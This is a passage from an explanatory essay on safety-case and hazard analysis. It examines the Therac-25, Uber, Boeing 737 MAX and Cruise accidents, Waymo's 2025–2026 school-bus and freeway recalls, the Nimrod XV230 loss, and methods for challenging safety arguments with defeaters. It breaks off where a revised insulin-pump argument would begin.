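The assessment should have started with the failed sensor and followed the false reading through every system that used it, including the cockpit warnings. Boeing could then have put pilots through the whole event in a simulator. If some had been slow or confused, Boeing would have had reason to raise the severity rating and to question whether one sensor should be able to trigger MCAS. Boeing's redesign deals with the fault before a pilot has to diagnose it. It requires both sensors to agree, limits MCAS to one activation in response to a false reading, and caps its force so that pilots can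 overcome it with the control column.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

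The evidence on this crash is less independent than in the other three cases. Cruise commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel looked mainly at what Cruise's staff knew and told regulators, while the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes. The public version of Exponent's analysis is redacted, as Koopman (2024) notes in an academic study of the crash based on both investigations. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

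Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash, and that is presumably the failure Cruise's designers had in mind. Cruise's software could also make an emergency stop and keep the car where it was. Which response it used depended on how it classified the collision.

According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first impact. After the taxi hit her, its software classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the taxi over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found: the taxi lost the woman's location, misidentified which part of the taxi had hit her, and got its own position wrong. CarExpert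 reports that a mapping error led the taxi to register that it had not yet reached the outermost lane, when it was already there. Exponent did not consider that a leading cause.

Better recognition of frontal impacts would help with this sequence of events. A fuller analysis would have covered what happens when the software misreads a collision for any reason and then moves the car. A car that stays put when nobody is underneath blocks a lane, but one that moves when somebody is underneath may kill them. If, for illustration, dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stay still unless the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 10,000. That is a much stricter test than deciding which kind of collision is most likely.

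Cruise's first accounts of the crash also left out what happened after the taxi stopped. Fortune, citing documents seen by Bloomberg, reported that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the taxi had stopped after hitting the woman. The stop was the part of the response that had worked. Cruise later acknowledged that California had suspended its driverless permits partly because the state believed the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

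### How the four compare

| Accident | Failure the designers had in mind | Safeguard they relied on | Path that got past it | What the analysis lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | A bad position switch | Switch logic that tolerates one fault | Software errors in editing and in checking the turntable | Software as a cause, and a check outside the computer |
| Uber, Tempe | Hard braking for a false alarm; software errors an alert person could correct | A one-second hold on braking; one operator | Unstable labels for a pedestrian while the operator looked at her phone | People crossing mid-block, and the chance that the operator was not watching |
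| Boeing 737 MAX | The stabiliser moving by itself | Prompt action by the pilots | A false sensor reading that triggered MCAS and several warnings together | The sensor failure, with all its effects in the cockpit |
| Cruise | Probably a second crash with a car stopped in traffic | Pulling over | A frontal impact misread as a side impact, with a person underneath | What happens if the car moves after misreading a collision |

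Only the Therac-25 is a pure case of single-mitigation fixation. After an incident, AECL fixed one suspected cause and announced that the machine was far safer, but patients kept receiving overdoses from other causes. The FAA's order between the two 737 MAX crashes comes fairly close, though the agency never claimed that it had removed the hazard, and Boeing was already working on the software. Uber's problem was more that it relied on one person to guard against too many different failures. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre injured someone directly, so it also belongs with safeguards that create a new hazard, as does MCAS.

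In all four accidents, the fault that created the danger also weakened the safeguard. At Tyler, the overdose was so intense that it overwhelmed the sensors meant to measure it, so the display showed too small a dose and the operator pressed the key to continue. The false reading that activated MCAS also set off multiple cockpit warnings just when the pilots needed to diagnose the problem. Uber's software could not warn its operator about a collision it had not predicted. Cruise's software based its next action on an incorrect assessment of the crash.

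This matters for any safety case that multiplies probabilities. Suppose a car's software misses one dangerous situation in 10,000, and a human operator misses one in 100. If the two are independent, both will miss one in a million. But if the operator has stopped paying attention because the software is usually right, and misses half of the situations that the software misses, both will miss one in 20,000, which is 50 times worse. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer, so one should expect a result closer to the second figure. A reviewer who finds the failure rates of two safeguards multiplied together should ask how a single fault would affect both.

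These accidents are mainly relevant to the hazard analysis behind a safety case. AECL and Boeing had analyzed hazards, while Uber's test group had no formal safety plan. The Nimrod military aircraft lost in 2006, by contrast, had a safety case.

### Hindsight and selection

The last column of that table is easy to fill in after an accident, because each event that led to a death then looks like something a competent engineer would have written down. An analyst working beforehand sees thousands of possible chains of events and does not know which one will matter.

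One way to reduce this bias is to count only what somebody had recorded before the accident. The Therac-25 and Uber cases still look bad by that test. The Hamilton consultant recommended an independent check for the Therac-25 before any of the last four overdoses, and Uber was already training its operators to expect people crossing mid-block. For Boeing, the evidence is more general. US rules already required cockpit alerts to be intelligible when several appear together, and the NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that found existing ways of assessing human error unsatisfactory. The published findings on Cruise cited here include no comparable warning from before the crash. Even this test is imperfect, because people look back for the warnings that came true, and the same files may hold dozens of equally reasonable warnings about things that never happened.

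Selection bias is harder to correct for. Investigators write reports about accidents, and an accident usually means that analysts missed some hazard. If one method of analysis found 99 of every 100 hazards and another found 50, accident reports would eventually describe hazards missed by both, and a reader could not tell from those reports which method was better. Comparing the methods would require knowing how many hazards each had caught, and engineers rarely publish an account of a crash they prevented at the design stage. Recalls, such as Waymo's in 2025 and 2026, widen the sample a little because a company can recall a product before it seriously hurts anyone, but a recall also starts from a fault that the original analysis missed.

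These four accidents were chosen from that already selective group because they fit the pattern. An accident in which a well-chosen safeguard broke would have been left out. A reviewer therefore cannot use them to estimate how common single-mitigation fixation is or what share of accidents it causes.

Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about how AECL developed its software or managed quality, and had to infer most of it from letters and other documents. They acknowledge that it is hard to describe events without unintentionally filtering them. An investigator who believes that accidents come from poor hazard analysis will tend to find poor hazard analysis, much as the Swedish investigators tended to stop at causes they already knew how to fix.

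These objections narrow what the accidents can show, but each is still useful as a counterexample to a particular inference. The Therac-25 shows that a manufacturer can repair a real defect and leave the hazard almost unchanged. The 737 MAX shows that pilots who cope with a simulated fault may not cope with the same fault when its other effects are present. Neither conclusion depends on how often such things happen. Whether a more thorough method would have found the missing paths in time is a separate question, and answering it requires studies in which analysts search for hazards without knowing the outcome.

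## Checking whether a fix removed the hazard in Waymo's 2025 and 2026 recalls

A recall usually leaves a longer record than an accident report, because the manufacturer has to state what was wrong and what it did about it, and the repaired vehicles then go back on the road. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has produced two such records since 2025. One concerns cars that drove past stopped school buses, and the other concerns cars that drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo changed its software in both cases, and more incidents followed. A reviewer has to determine whether each fix removed the hazard or only blocked one causal path to it.

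### The school-bus recall

Texas and other states require drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a folding sign on the side of the bus). On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Investigators noted in the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week, and they thought earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

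Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a kind of safeguard, a feature meant to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo, the feature caused no trouble at school buses until a release dated 20 August changed another part of the software, which predicts what other road users will do. The safeguard then became dangerous because the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the way.

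Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the rate at which cars were passing buses. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus, and it includes other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

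Waymo identified a mechanism, the release that triggered it and the change that would stop it. This was a far better diagnosis than AECL's guess at a faulty switch after the Hamilton overdose. But an engineer can diagnose one path to a hazard well and still leave other paths unexamined.

Waymo said that its updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). By then, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo believed the fixes were sufficient to boost safety and declined to suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal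 school bus passing*).

Evidence about the correction could support the claim that performance had improved. To justify driving near schools at pickup time, Waymo also needed to show that the remaining risk was acceptable, whatever its cause. Keeping the cars away at those hours would have blocked every path to the hazard, including unlisted ones, while the company gathered evidence about the remaining risk. It would also have left some people without a ride or sent them to human drivers, so declining to do it was not obviously unreasonable.

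### A correct stop and a wrong answer

Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came towards a school bus that was picking up students. It was the first vehicle to stop, and three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver went past before the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a human driver following it did the same. Nobody was hurt. This sequence comes from NTSB's preliminary, video-based account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

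Nothing in that account suggests the old fault had returned. The car stopped, waited, asked for help and acted on the answer. An engineer who tested the November correction by putting a car in front of a simulated bus and checking that it stayed until the arm folded would probably have recorded a pass. To expose this failure, the test would have had to include the remote worker and allow the worker to be wrong. An STPA would raise that sort of case by treating the worker's answer as a control action.

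School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings. The agency described a worker's wrong answer to the car's question about the bus's signals but has not determined a probable cause. The illegal pass also required the car's software to be unsure about the signals and Waymo's designers to let one worker's "No" send the car past a bus. School Bus Fleet also reports that Waymo and the district were running tests to understand the buses' lighting patterns, so the company was evidently looking at detection as well as the worker's mistake.

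By late January the district had documented 23 incidents and said they had continued after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo cars. The agency uses recall queries to check whether a manufacturer's remedy was good enough, including for ordinary defects. For example, NHTSA's *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures* (2025) closed an unrelated query that had run for about five months and listed 63 reports.

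According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA wrote in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but kept the total confidential. In its query, the agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but opening it is not a finding that the fix failed.

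### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures that made its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones separating their lane from a closed one and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

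The company restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had identified and dealt with the root causes. It recalled 3,871 cars and began installing new software on 16 June. The software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

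Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times. The resulting recall notice, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), describes a software update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered a coned-off construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on another freeway tried to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

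California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. The department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 cars. It was still working on a remedy at the end of the month, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

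| When | Path found | Remedy | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **School buses** | | | |
| September to November 2025 | Car waits for a bus, decides it is in the way and drives on | Staying put takes priority; on all cars by 17 November | A remote worker's wrong answer on 12 January, and other incidents NHTSA has yet to explain |
| January 2026 onwards | Wrong answer from a remote worker; other causes unpublished | "Significant improvements", in Waymo's words | Waymo reports no citations since March; NHTSA opens its query on 6 November |
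| **Freeways** | | | |
| April 2026 | Cars miss ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions, then better awareness of closures | Seven cars drive between cones in the Bay Area |
| May 2026 | Cars give other hazards too much weight, or fail to recognise the construction zone | Freeway restrictions, then the June software | Eight entries into closed lanes from 1 October |
| October to 6 November 2026 | Cars enter closed lanes in what Waymo calls unusual circumstances | Update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | Three more entries on 9 November |
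| 9 November 2026 | Cars enter a coned-off zone on Highway 101 | No freeway driving; software still in development | No further entry reported by 30 November |

### Sorting what happens after a fix

Suppose a car passes a stopped school bus a month after the fix. The car may never have received the new software, or it may have received it and still classified itself as blocking the bus. It may also have passed the bus for a different reason, or because of the fix itself. A reviewer needs the car's logs to tell these causes apart, because they all look the same from outside the car.

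The 12 January incident appears to have had a different cause. NHTSA has not published enough about the other later incidents for outsiders to classify them by cause. The Phoenix and Bay Area freeway incidents look like they had different causes, since missing a sign on a ramp is a different failure from steering between cones at speed. The autumn incidents are harder to classify. The June software was meant to improve how cars recognised construction zones, so if the cars in November failed to recognise one, the remedy fell short on the problem it was built to fix. In that case, better testing of the remedy might have helped.

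How broadly the log describes the hazard also matters. Waymo's summer recall concerned cars entering freeway construction zones and driving through them at speed, and its November recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Neither description obviously covers a car trying to pass police who are slowing traffic. An entry such as "car enters part of a road that workers or police have closed or are controlling" would cover all of these events, and a team using it in May would have had reason to ask about police as well as cones. However, an entry as broad as "car drives unsafely" would cover everything and could never be closed.

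It would be unfair to call this whole record single-mitigation fixation. Companies that fix problems promptly often find causal paths one at a time, which can look much like fixation from outside. The difference is in what the company concludes, and what driving it allows, between fixes. In May, Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it had looked for root causes. It also made them slow down when they might be in a construction zone, which reduces the danger however a car got there, much as the Therac-25's later radiation circuit cut the beam whatever the cause. The school-bus decision is more open to criticism, because Waymo kept driving at pickup time while relying largely on one set of updates.

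The California order also shifted the burden of proof to Waymo, which can return to the freeways when it satisfies the state that its corrections work. Until then, keeping driverless cars off the freeways protects road crews from every path to harm from these cars, listed or not.

### Waymo's defence

Waymo reported no collisions in either sequence. In the school-bus filing, it noted that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid pedestrians, so a child who stepped out would have had some protection. The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November followed a collision, but it concerned how cars respond to police directing traffic at intersections (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Separately from the school-bus query, federal investigators are examining a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child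 near a school in Santa Monica.

The absence of collisions is reassuring, but few incidents are known. If one illegal pass in every hundred hit a child, there would still be about a three in four chance of 30 passes without a collision. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then went on while a student was crossing the street.

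Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. If that is right, it is a strong argument for having the cars on the road, and it should count against any restriction that would put more people in ordinary cars. But a reviewer can't use it to judge whether the school-bus fix worked. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a fault that its owner could remove. The fault would also barely affect an overall crash rate, since encounters with stopped school buses make up a tiny part of all driving.

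Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. They drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January, and they committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations the Austin district recorded that school year. Waymo's 23 violations are few by comparison, but Austin has vastly more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the counts don't show that Waymo's cars are better at stopping for school buses. A fair comparison would need to account for how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus. Waymo's safety board looked at rates of illegal passing by human drivers before deciding on the recall, so the company has at least attempted such a comparison.

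### Comparing incidents before and after

A single later incident is enough to refute the claim that a fix removed a hazard, provided the car had the fix and the incident is an instance of that hazard. This test doesn't require knowing how many miles the fleet drove. Measuring how much a fix has helped is harder, and comparing incident counts from before and after the fix can mislead.

NHTSA's statement about the majority of incidents is a good example. The faulty software was in wide use from about mid-September 2025, and the fix was on every car by 17 November, roughly 45 school days later. On a typical US school calendar, there were perhaps 170 more school days between then and the opening of the query. Suppose the fleet passed one bus illegally on each school day before the fix, and met buses equally often afterwards. This table shows what an investigator would have counted on 6 November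 2026, depending on how well the fix worked.

| Share of illegal passes the fix prevented | Before the fix | After the fix | Share of all incidents that came after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 170 | 79% |
| 50% | 45 | 85 | 65% |
| 70% | 45 | 51 | 53% |
| 90% | 45 | 17 | 27% |

We would therefore expect most incidents to come after the fix if it did nothing, and also if it prevented 70% of illegal passes. If it had prevented 90%, a majority after the fix would be surprising unless something else had changed. In general, if the cars had *k* times as many opportunities to pass a bus after the fix as before it, most incidents should come afterwards whenever the fix prevents less than 1 − 1/*k* of them. With 170 days after the fix and 45 before it, that threshold is about 74%. The agency has not published the period its count covers, and a longer period before the fix would lower the threshold.

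School days only approximate the number of opportunities for an illegal pass, and miles driven are a better measure only if they are comparable in time and place. A car on suburban streets at 7:30 a.m. meets far more school buses than one working downtown at night. Fleet size is also an imperfect measure. Waymo's total grew to 4,488 cars by November 2026, but the query covers only cars with the fifth-generation system, and their number had fallen slightly since the recall, from 3,067 to 2,895. The best denominator would be the number of times a car met a stopped school bus with its signals on. Waymo could presumably extract that from its logs, since its engineers noticed in October 2025 that the rate of illegal passes had gone up.

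Another difficulty is that incident counts depend on how hard people look. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it had a single media report. Within two months the agency had sent Waymo a formal request for information, and the Austin district was collecting footage from cameras on its buses. More people looking will find more incidents, even if the cars are behaving no worse. The count also depends on what people record. For Austin alone, published figures include 19 documented violations in November, 23 by late January, and eight traffic citations in NHTSA's filing a year later. These figures may all be correct, but they aren't suitable for a before-and-after comparison.

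Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citations since March is encouraging. The period includes the start of a new school year, but also the summer holidays. A citation also requires somebody to see the incident, identify the car and issue a ticket. The first incident Waymo traced to the fault, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring. A statement that Waymo's logs show no incidents since March would be stronger.

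The Austin district's tally has the advantage of coming from one source. It stood at 19 incidents in late November, 20 by early January and 23 by late January. The first 19 occurred over about 70 school days, starting in August. The next four occurred over about 28, because Thanksgiving and the winter holidays fell in that period. The rate per school day fell by about half, but with only four later incidents, the drop could be due to chance.

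Whether the June remedy reduced freeway entries into construction zones depends on when the count begins. Waymo's summer filing lists 13 entries between 11 April and 18 May, about two and a half a week. Between 25 June, when Waymo returned to freeways, and 9 November, there were 11 reported entries, about one every two weeks. On that comparison, the remedy seems to have prevented more than three-quarters of them. But starting the count at the first known incident inflates the earlier rate. Counting from November 2025, when public freeway rides began, gives about one entry every two weeks before the remedy as well, and so no improvement. Neither calculation accounts for freeway mileage, which probably changed over the year.

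These entries also came in clusters. Seven happened on one day in May, five on one day in April, and three on 9 November at a single closure. Cars running the same software will tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, so three cars at one closure provide much less than three times the evidence of one. It makes more sense to count how many closures Waymo cars approached and how many they handled correctly. Clustering can also produce long gaps between entries. If the list in the November recall is complete, the cars had gone 14 weeks without an entry before 1 October, and a reviewer in September might well have marked the hazard as resolved.

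The bus cameras partly solve the reporting problem because they also record human drivers. If a district installs more cameras or reviews more footage, recorded violations should rise for everybody, so a fall in Waymo's share of the total would be better evidence of improvement than a fall in its count. Comparing shares also accounts for holidays, but not for changes in how much Waymo drives near schools. A reviewer would therefore still need Waymo's monthly figures on encounters with stopped buses, with each illegal pass assigned to the path that caused it.

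## How safety arguments leave hazards out and how to challenge them

A regulator can reopen a recall when new incidents come in. Whoever reviews a safety case usually has to find the gap before anything has gone wrong, working from a document and conversations with the people who wrote it. In outline, the main argument of many safety cases runs like this:

> The hazard log lists 20 hazards. We have controlled all 20. Therefore the system is safe.

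The conclusion follows only if the log contains every hazard that matters, and authors often leave that premise unstated. Engineers may then spend years gathering sound evidence that they have controlled the 20 hazards in the log, and a hazard missing from it can still kill someone.

A hazard can also drop out of the argument after someone has listed it. The team may mark it as controlled because a safeguard blocks one causal path, as the insulin pump's limiter does. Or the team may never finish assessing it, while a summary elsewhere in the safety case describes the whole list as dealt with. Investigators found an unfinished entry of this kind after a British military aircraft caught fire in 2006.

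### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft dating from the 1960s, refuelled in mid-air and headed for its patrol area over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew reported warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

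A duct low in the fuselage carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut down and restart engines in flight. The duct could reach about 400 degrees and was close to fuel. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* gives an overflow during refuelling as the most likely source of the fuel that ignited. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic fire suppression system.

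Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the official inquiry quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

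According to the review's executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot duct, was both open and unclassified, and nobody had assessed it properly.

The hazard that destroyed XV230 was in the log, so a reviewer who checked only for an entry on fire near the duct would have been satisfied. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the work. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the ministry accepted the result with little challenge, and that the review regretted that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ had asked "some intelligent questions". They could have asked how many entries were still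 open.

The review traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for 30 years. To people who believe that, an open entry in a hazard log looks like unfinished paperwork. The flying record was evidence, but about an aircraft that the RAF had since modified for air-to-air refuelling, kept in service past its planned retirement and used much more heavily. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had also alarmed nobody. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech Haddon-Cave gave after becoming a judge, adds that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped to write the safety case and that few people there knew it existed.

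The Nimrod's long record gave people a reason to stop looking for hazards, much as single-mitigation fixation does. It was not a case of that fixation, though, because that bay had no safeguard against fire.

Haddon-Cave concluded that XV230 would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. He made that judgement in hindsight, and BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). Criticism of the safety case depends less on hindsight than most, because H73 was in writing before the accident and its status showed that the work was unfinished.

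The review recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "Risk Cases", to remind authors to manage risk rather than assume safety. It also recommended that they be short and that the people who fly and maintain the aircraft have a major role in writing them. Britain's Military Aviation Authority observes in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that all too often a safety case is still a store of evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to the claim.

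### Whether safety cases encourage the error

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote both the *STPA Handbook* and the Therac-25 investigation, thinks the problem goes beyond one bad safety case. The best-known objection in her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. An engineer asked to show that an insulin pump is safe will probably test the limiter, while one asked how the pump could put a patient in a coma is more likely to ask what happens if the patient misses a meal. STPA, the method Leveson favours, starts by asking how a system could cause harm. Hawkins also lists her objections that teams often write the safety case after finishing the design, when it can no longer change anything, and that the work turns into producing a document.

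Peter Wilkinson, who had helped to develop Britain's offshore safety case regime, replied to Leveson in December 2011. She had written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this and said that North Sea data did not support it, though the figures he cited began several years after the regime did. He also thought she relied too heavily on Nimrod, which he called "a seriously flawed safety case model". He proposed countering confirmation bias with a capable regulator who challenges what operators submit. He cited a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore regulations had improved hazard identification. That review dealt with *perceived* benefits, so it is weak evidence that operators found more hazards.

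Others doubt that the bias is specific to safety cases. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin argued that assessors face the same kinds of argument and evidence under any regime. He knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to assessors working with safety cases. The assessors he worked with, about six to twelve people, seemed to approach both in the same way. His argument is reasonable but limited, since it rests mostly on personal impression.

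This remedy applies only to the assessor's review. If a team has looked only for evidence of safety, the assessor cannot weigh contrary evidence that nobody collected. If Ladkin is right that other forms of certification are no different, they also need a remedy.

None of these writers had the data to settle the question. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins found very little serious research on whether safety cases are worth what they cost. They consider confirmation bias a credible criticism of safety cases. The main study of effectiveness they found, from 2017, relied entirely on existing literature and interviews, and they describe reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Most other safety methods have the same problem. They outline a better study to compare aircraft software assured with a structured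 safety case, a detailed hazard log, or the documents that the industry's software standard requires, by counting software-related safety events over five years. They admit it is unclear whether industry would pay for such work.

In interviews for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018), three of the nine participants said that writing a safety case made them think more rigorously. One analyst described writing down an assumption and only then wondering whether there was any evidence for it. Some participants also worried that manufacturers could leave out aspects of safety through bias or self-interest. The researchers had invited 45 people, so the nine who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

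Nobody has shown whether people who write safety cases miss more or fewer hazards than people who use other methods. Haddon-Cave had more reason than most to give up on safety cases, but he still called them "invaluable" in 2017.

### How to challenge a safety case

*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) recommends adding an explicit claim that the listed hazards "are the only hazards". Nobody can prove this, but once it is part of the argument, it needs evidence like any other claim. The team has to explain how it searched for hazards, how diligently it did so, and how well the method has worked before. A matching claim for the causal paths under each hazard is also worth adding, because a team can list every hazard and still miss most of the ways one of them comes about.

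Hawkins would put this material in a separate "confidence argument" to keep the main argument short and focused on risk. Rushby thinks such arguments are a mistake, partly because there is no clear test of whether they are adequate. It matters more to a reviewer that the claim exists and that someone is responsible for defending it.

**Write defeaters.** A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, and each calls for a different question:

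- For a claim, ask what would show that it is false. A record of a patient who collapsed while using the pump correctly would do so. Philosophers call this a rebutting defeater.
- For an inference, ask how all the evidence could be true and the claim still false. This is an undercutting defeater, and it is the one most likely to expose single-mitigation fixation.
- For a piece of evidence, ask why it might be wrong or irrelevant. Perhaps the testers used an older version of the software. This is an undermining defeater.

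Hawkins has authors do this each time they divide a claim into smaller ones, before going further. He advises them to concentrate on doubts that could seriously damage the argument, and accepts that sometimes they will find none. *A taxonomy of fallacies in system safety arguments* (William Greenwell and three colleagues, 2006) can help them check the inferences. One error to look for is treating the absence of a disaster as proof that there is no danger, as people did when they believed that 30 years of flying had shown the Nimrod to be safe.

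**Someone should argue that the system is unsafe.** The safety case's authors should try this first, while the design is still easy to change, but they will find it hard to attack their own work. Rushby recommends several reviewers with different points of view. At least one should use or maintain the system, which the authors never arranged for the Nimrod safety case. Reviewers also need permission to attack the substance of the argument. A former railway inspector told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that, in his experience, auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

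Hawkins allows five kinds of answer to each defeater. Those making the safety argument can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument, give reasons to trust the item in question, show that the people operating the system will deal with the problem, or arrange to monitor for it once the system is in use.

The response to a challenge should address everything the challenge casts doubt on. In Hawkins's version of the insulin pump example, a challenger points out that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which the hazard log does not mention. The team adds allergic reactions to the log and a matching claim to the argument. This addresses the allergy hazard, but a reviewer should also ask why the original search missed a hazard already known from other pumps, and what else it may have missed.

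**A safety case should record the doubts that remain.** Haddon-Cave passes on advice from the safety researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly, who suggest arguing that "the risks are controlled" instead of that "the system is safe", and saying where more work is needed. Hawkins would also record the defeaters that the team has refuted, so that later readers can see what the team considered and why it was satisfied. The record should include who accepted each open doubt and what would make them reconsider.

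### One argument before and after

The makers of the hypothetical insulin pump first claimed that it "does not" lower a patient's blood sugar below the safe minimum. They supported this claim only with the limiter, which stopped 990 of 1,000 over-deliveries in bench tests.

A nurse and an engineer from another team might spend an afternoon writing defeaters that take the makers the next two months to answer.

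| Defeater | What it attacks | What the makers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limiter failed in ten trials | The claim that the pump "does not" cause low blood sugar | Investigated all ten failures and replaced "does not" with a rate | Resolved |
| Someone may enter the wrong prescription, and the limiter will enforce it | The inference from the limiter to the hazard | Added a check by a second person, which caught half the errors in trials | Partly resolved |
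| A patient may get the right dose and skip lunch | The same inference | Added a warning to the training; no evidence yet that it helps | Open |
| The testers may have used only fully charged batteries | The evidence | Repeated the trials on low batteries, with similar results | Refuted |
| There may be paths that nobody on the team has thought of | The completeness of the list of paths | Had nurses use the pump on simulated patients for a month; they found nothing new | Open |

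The revised argument reads:

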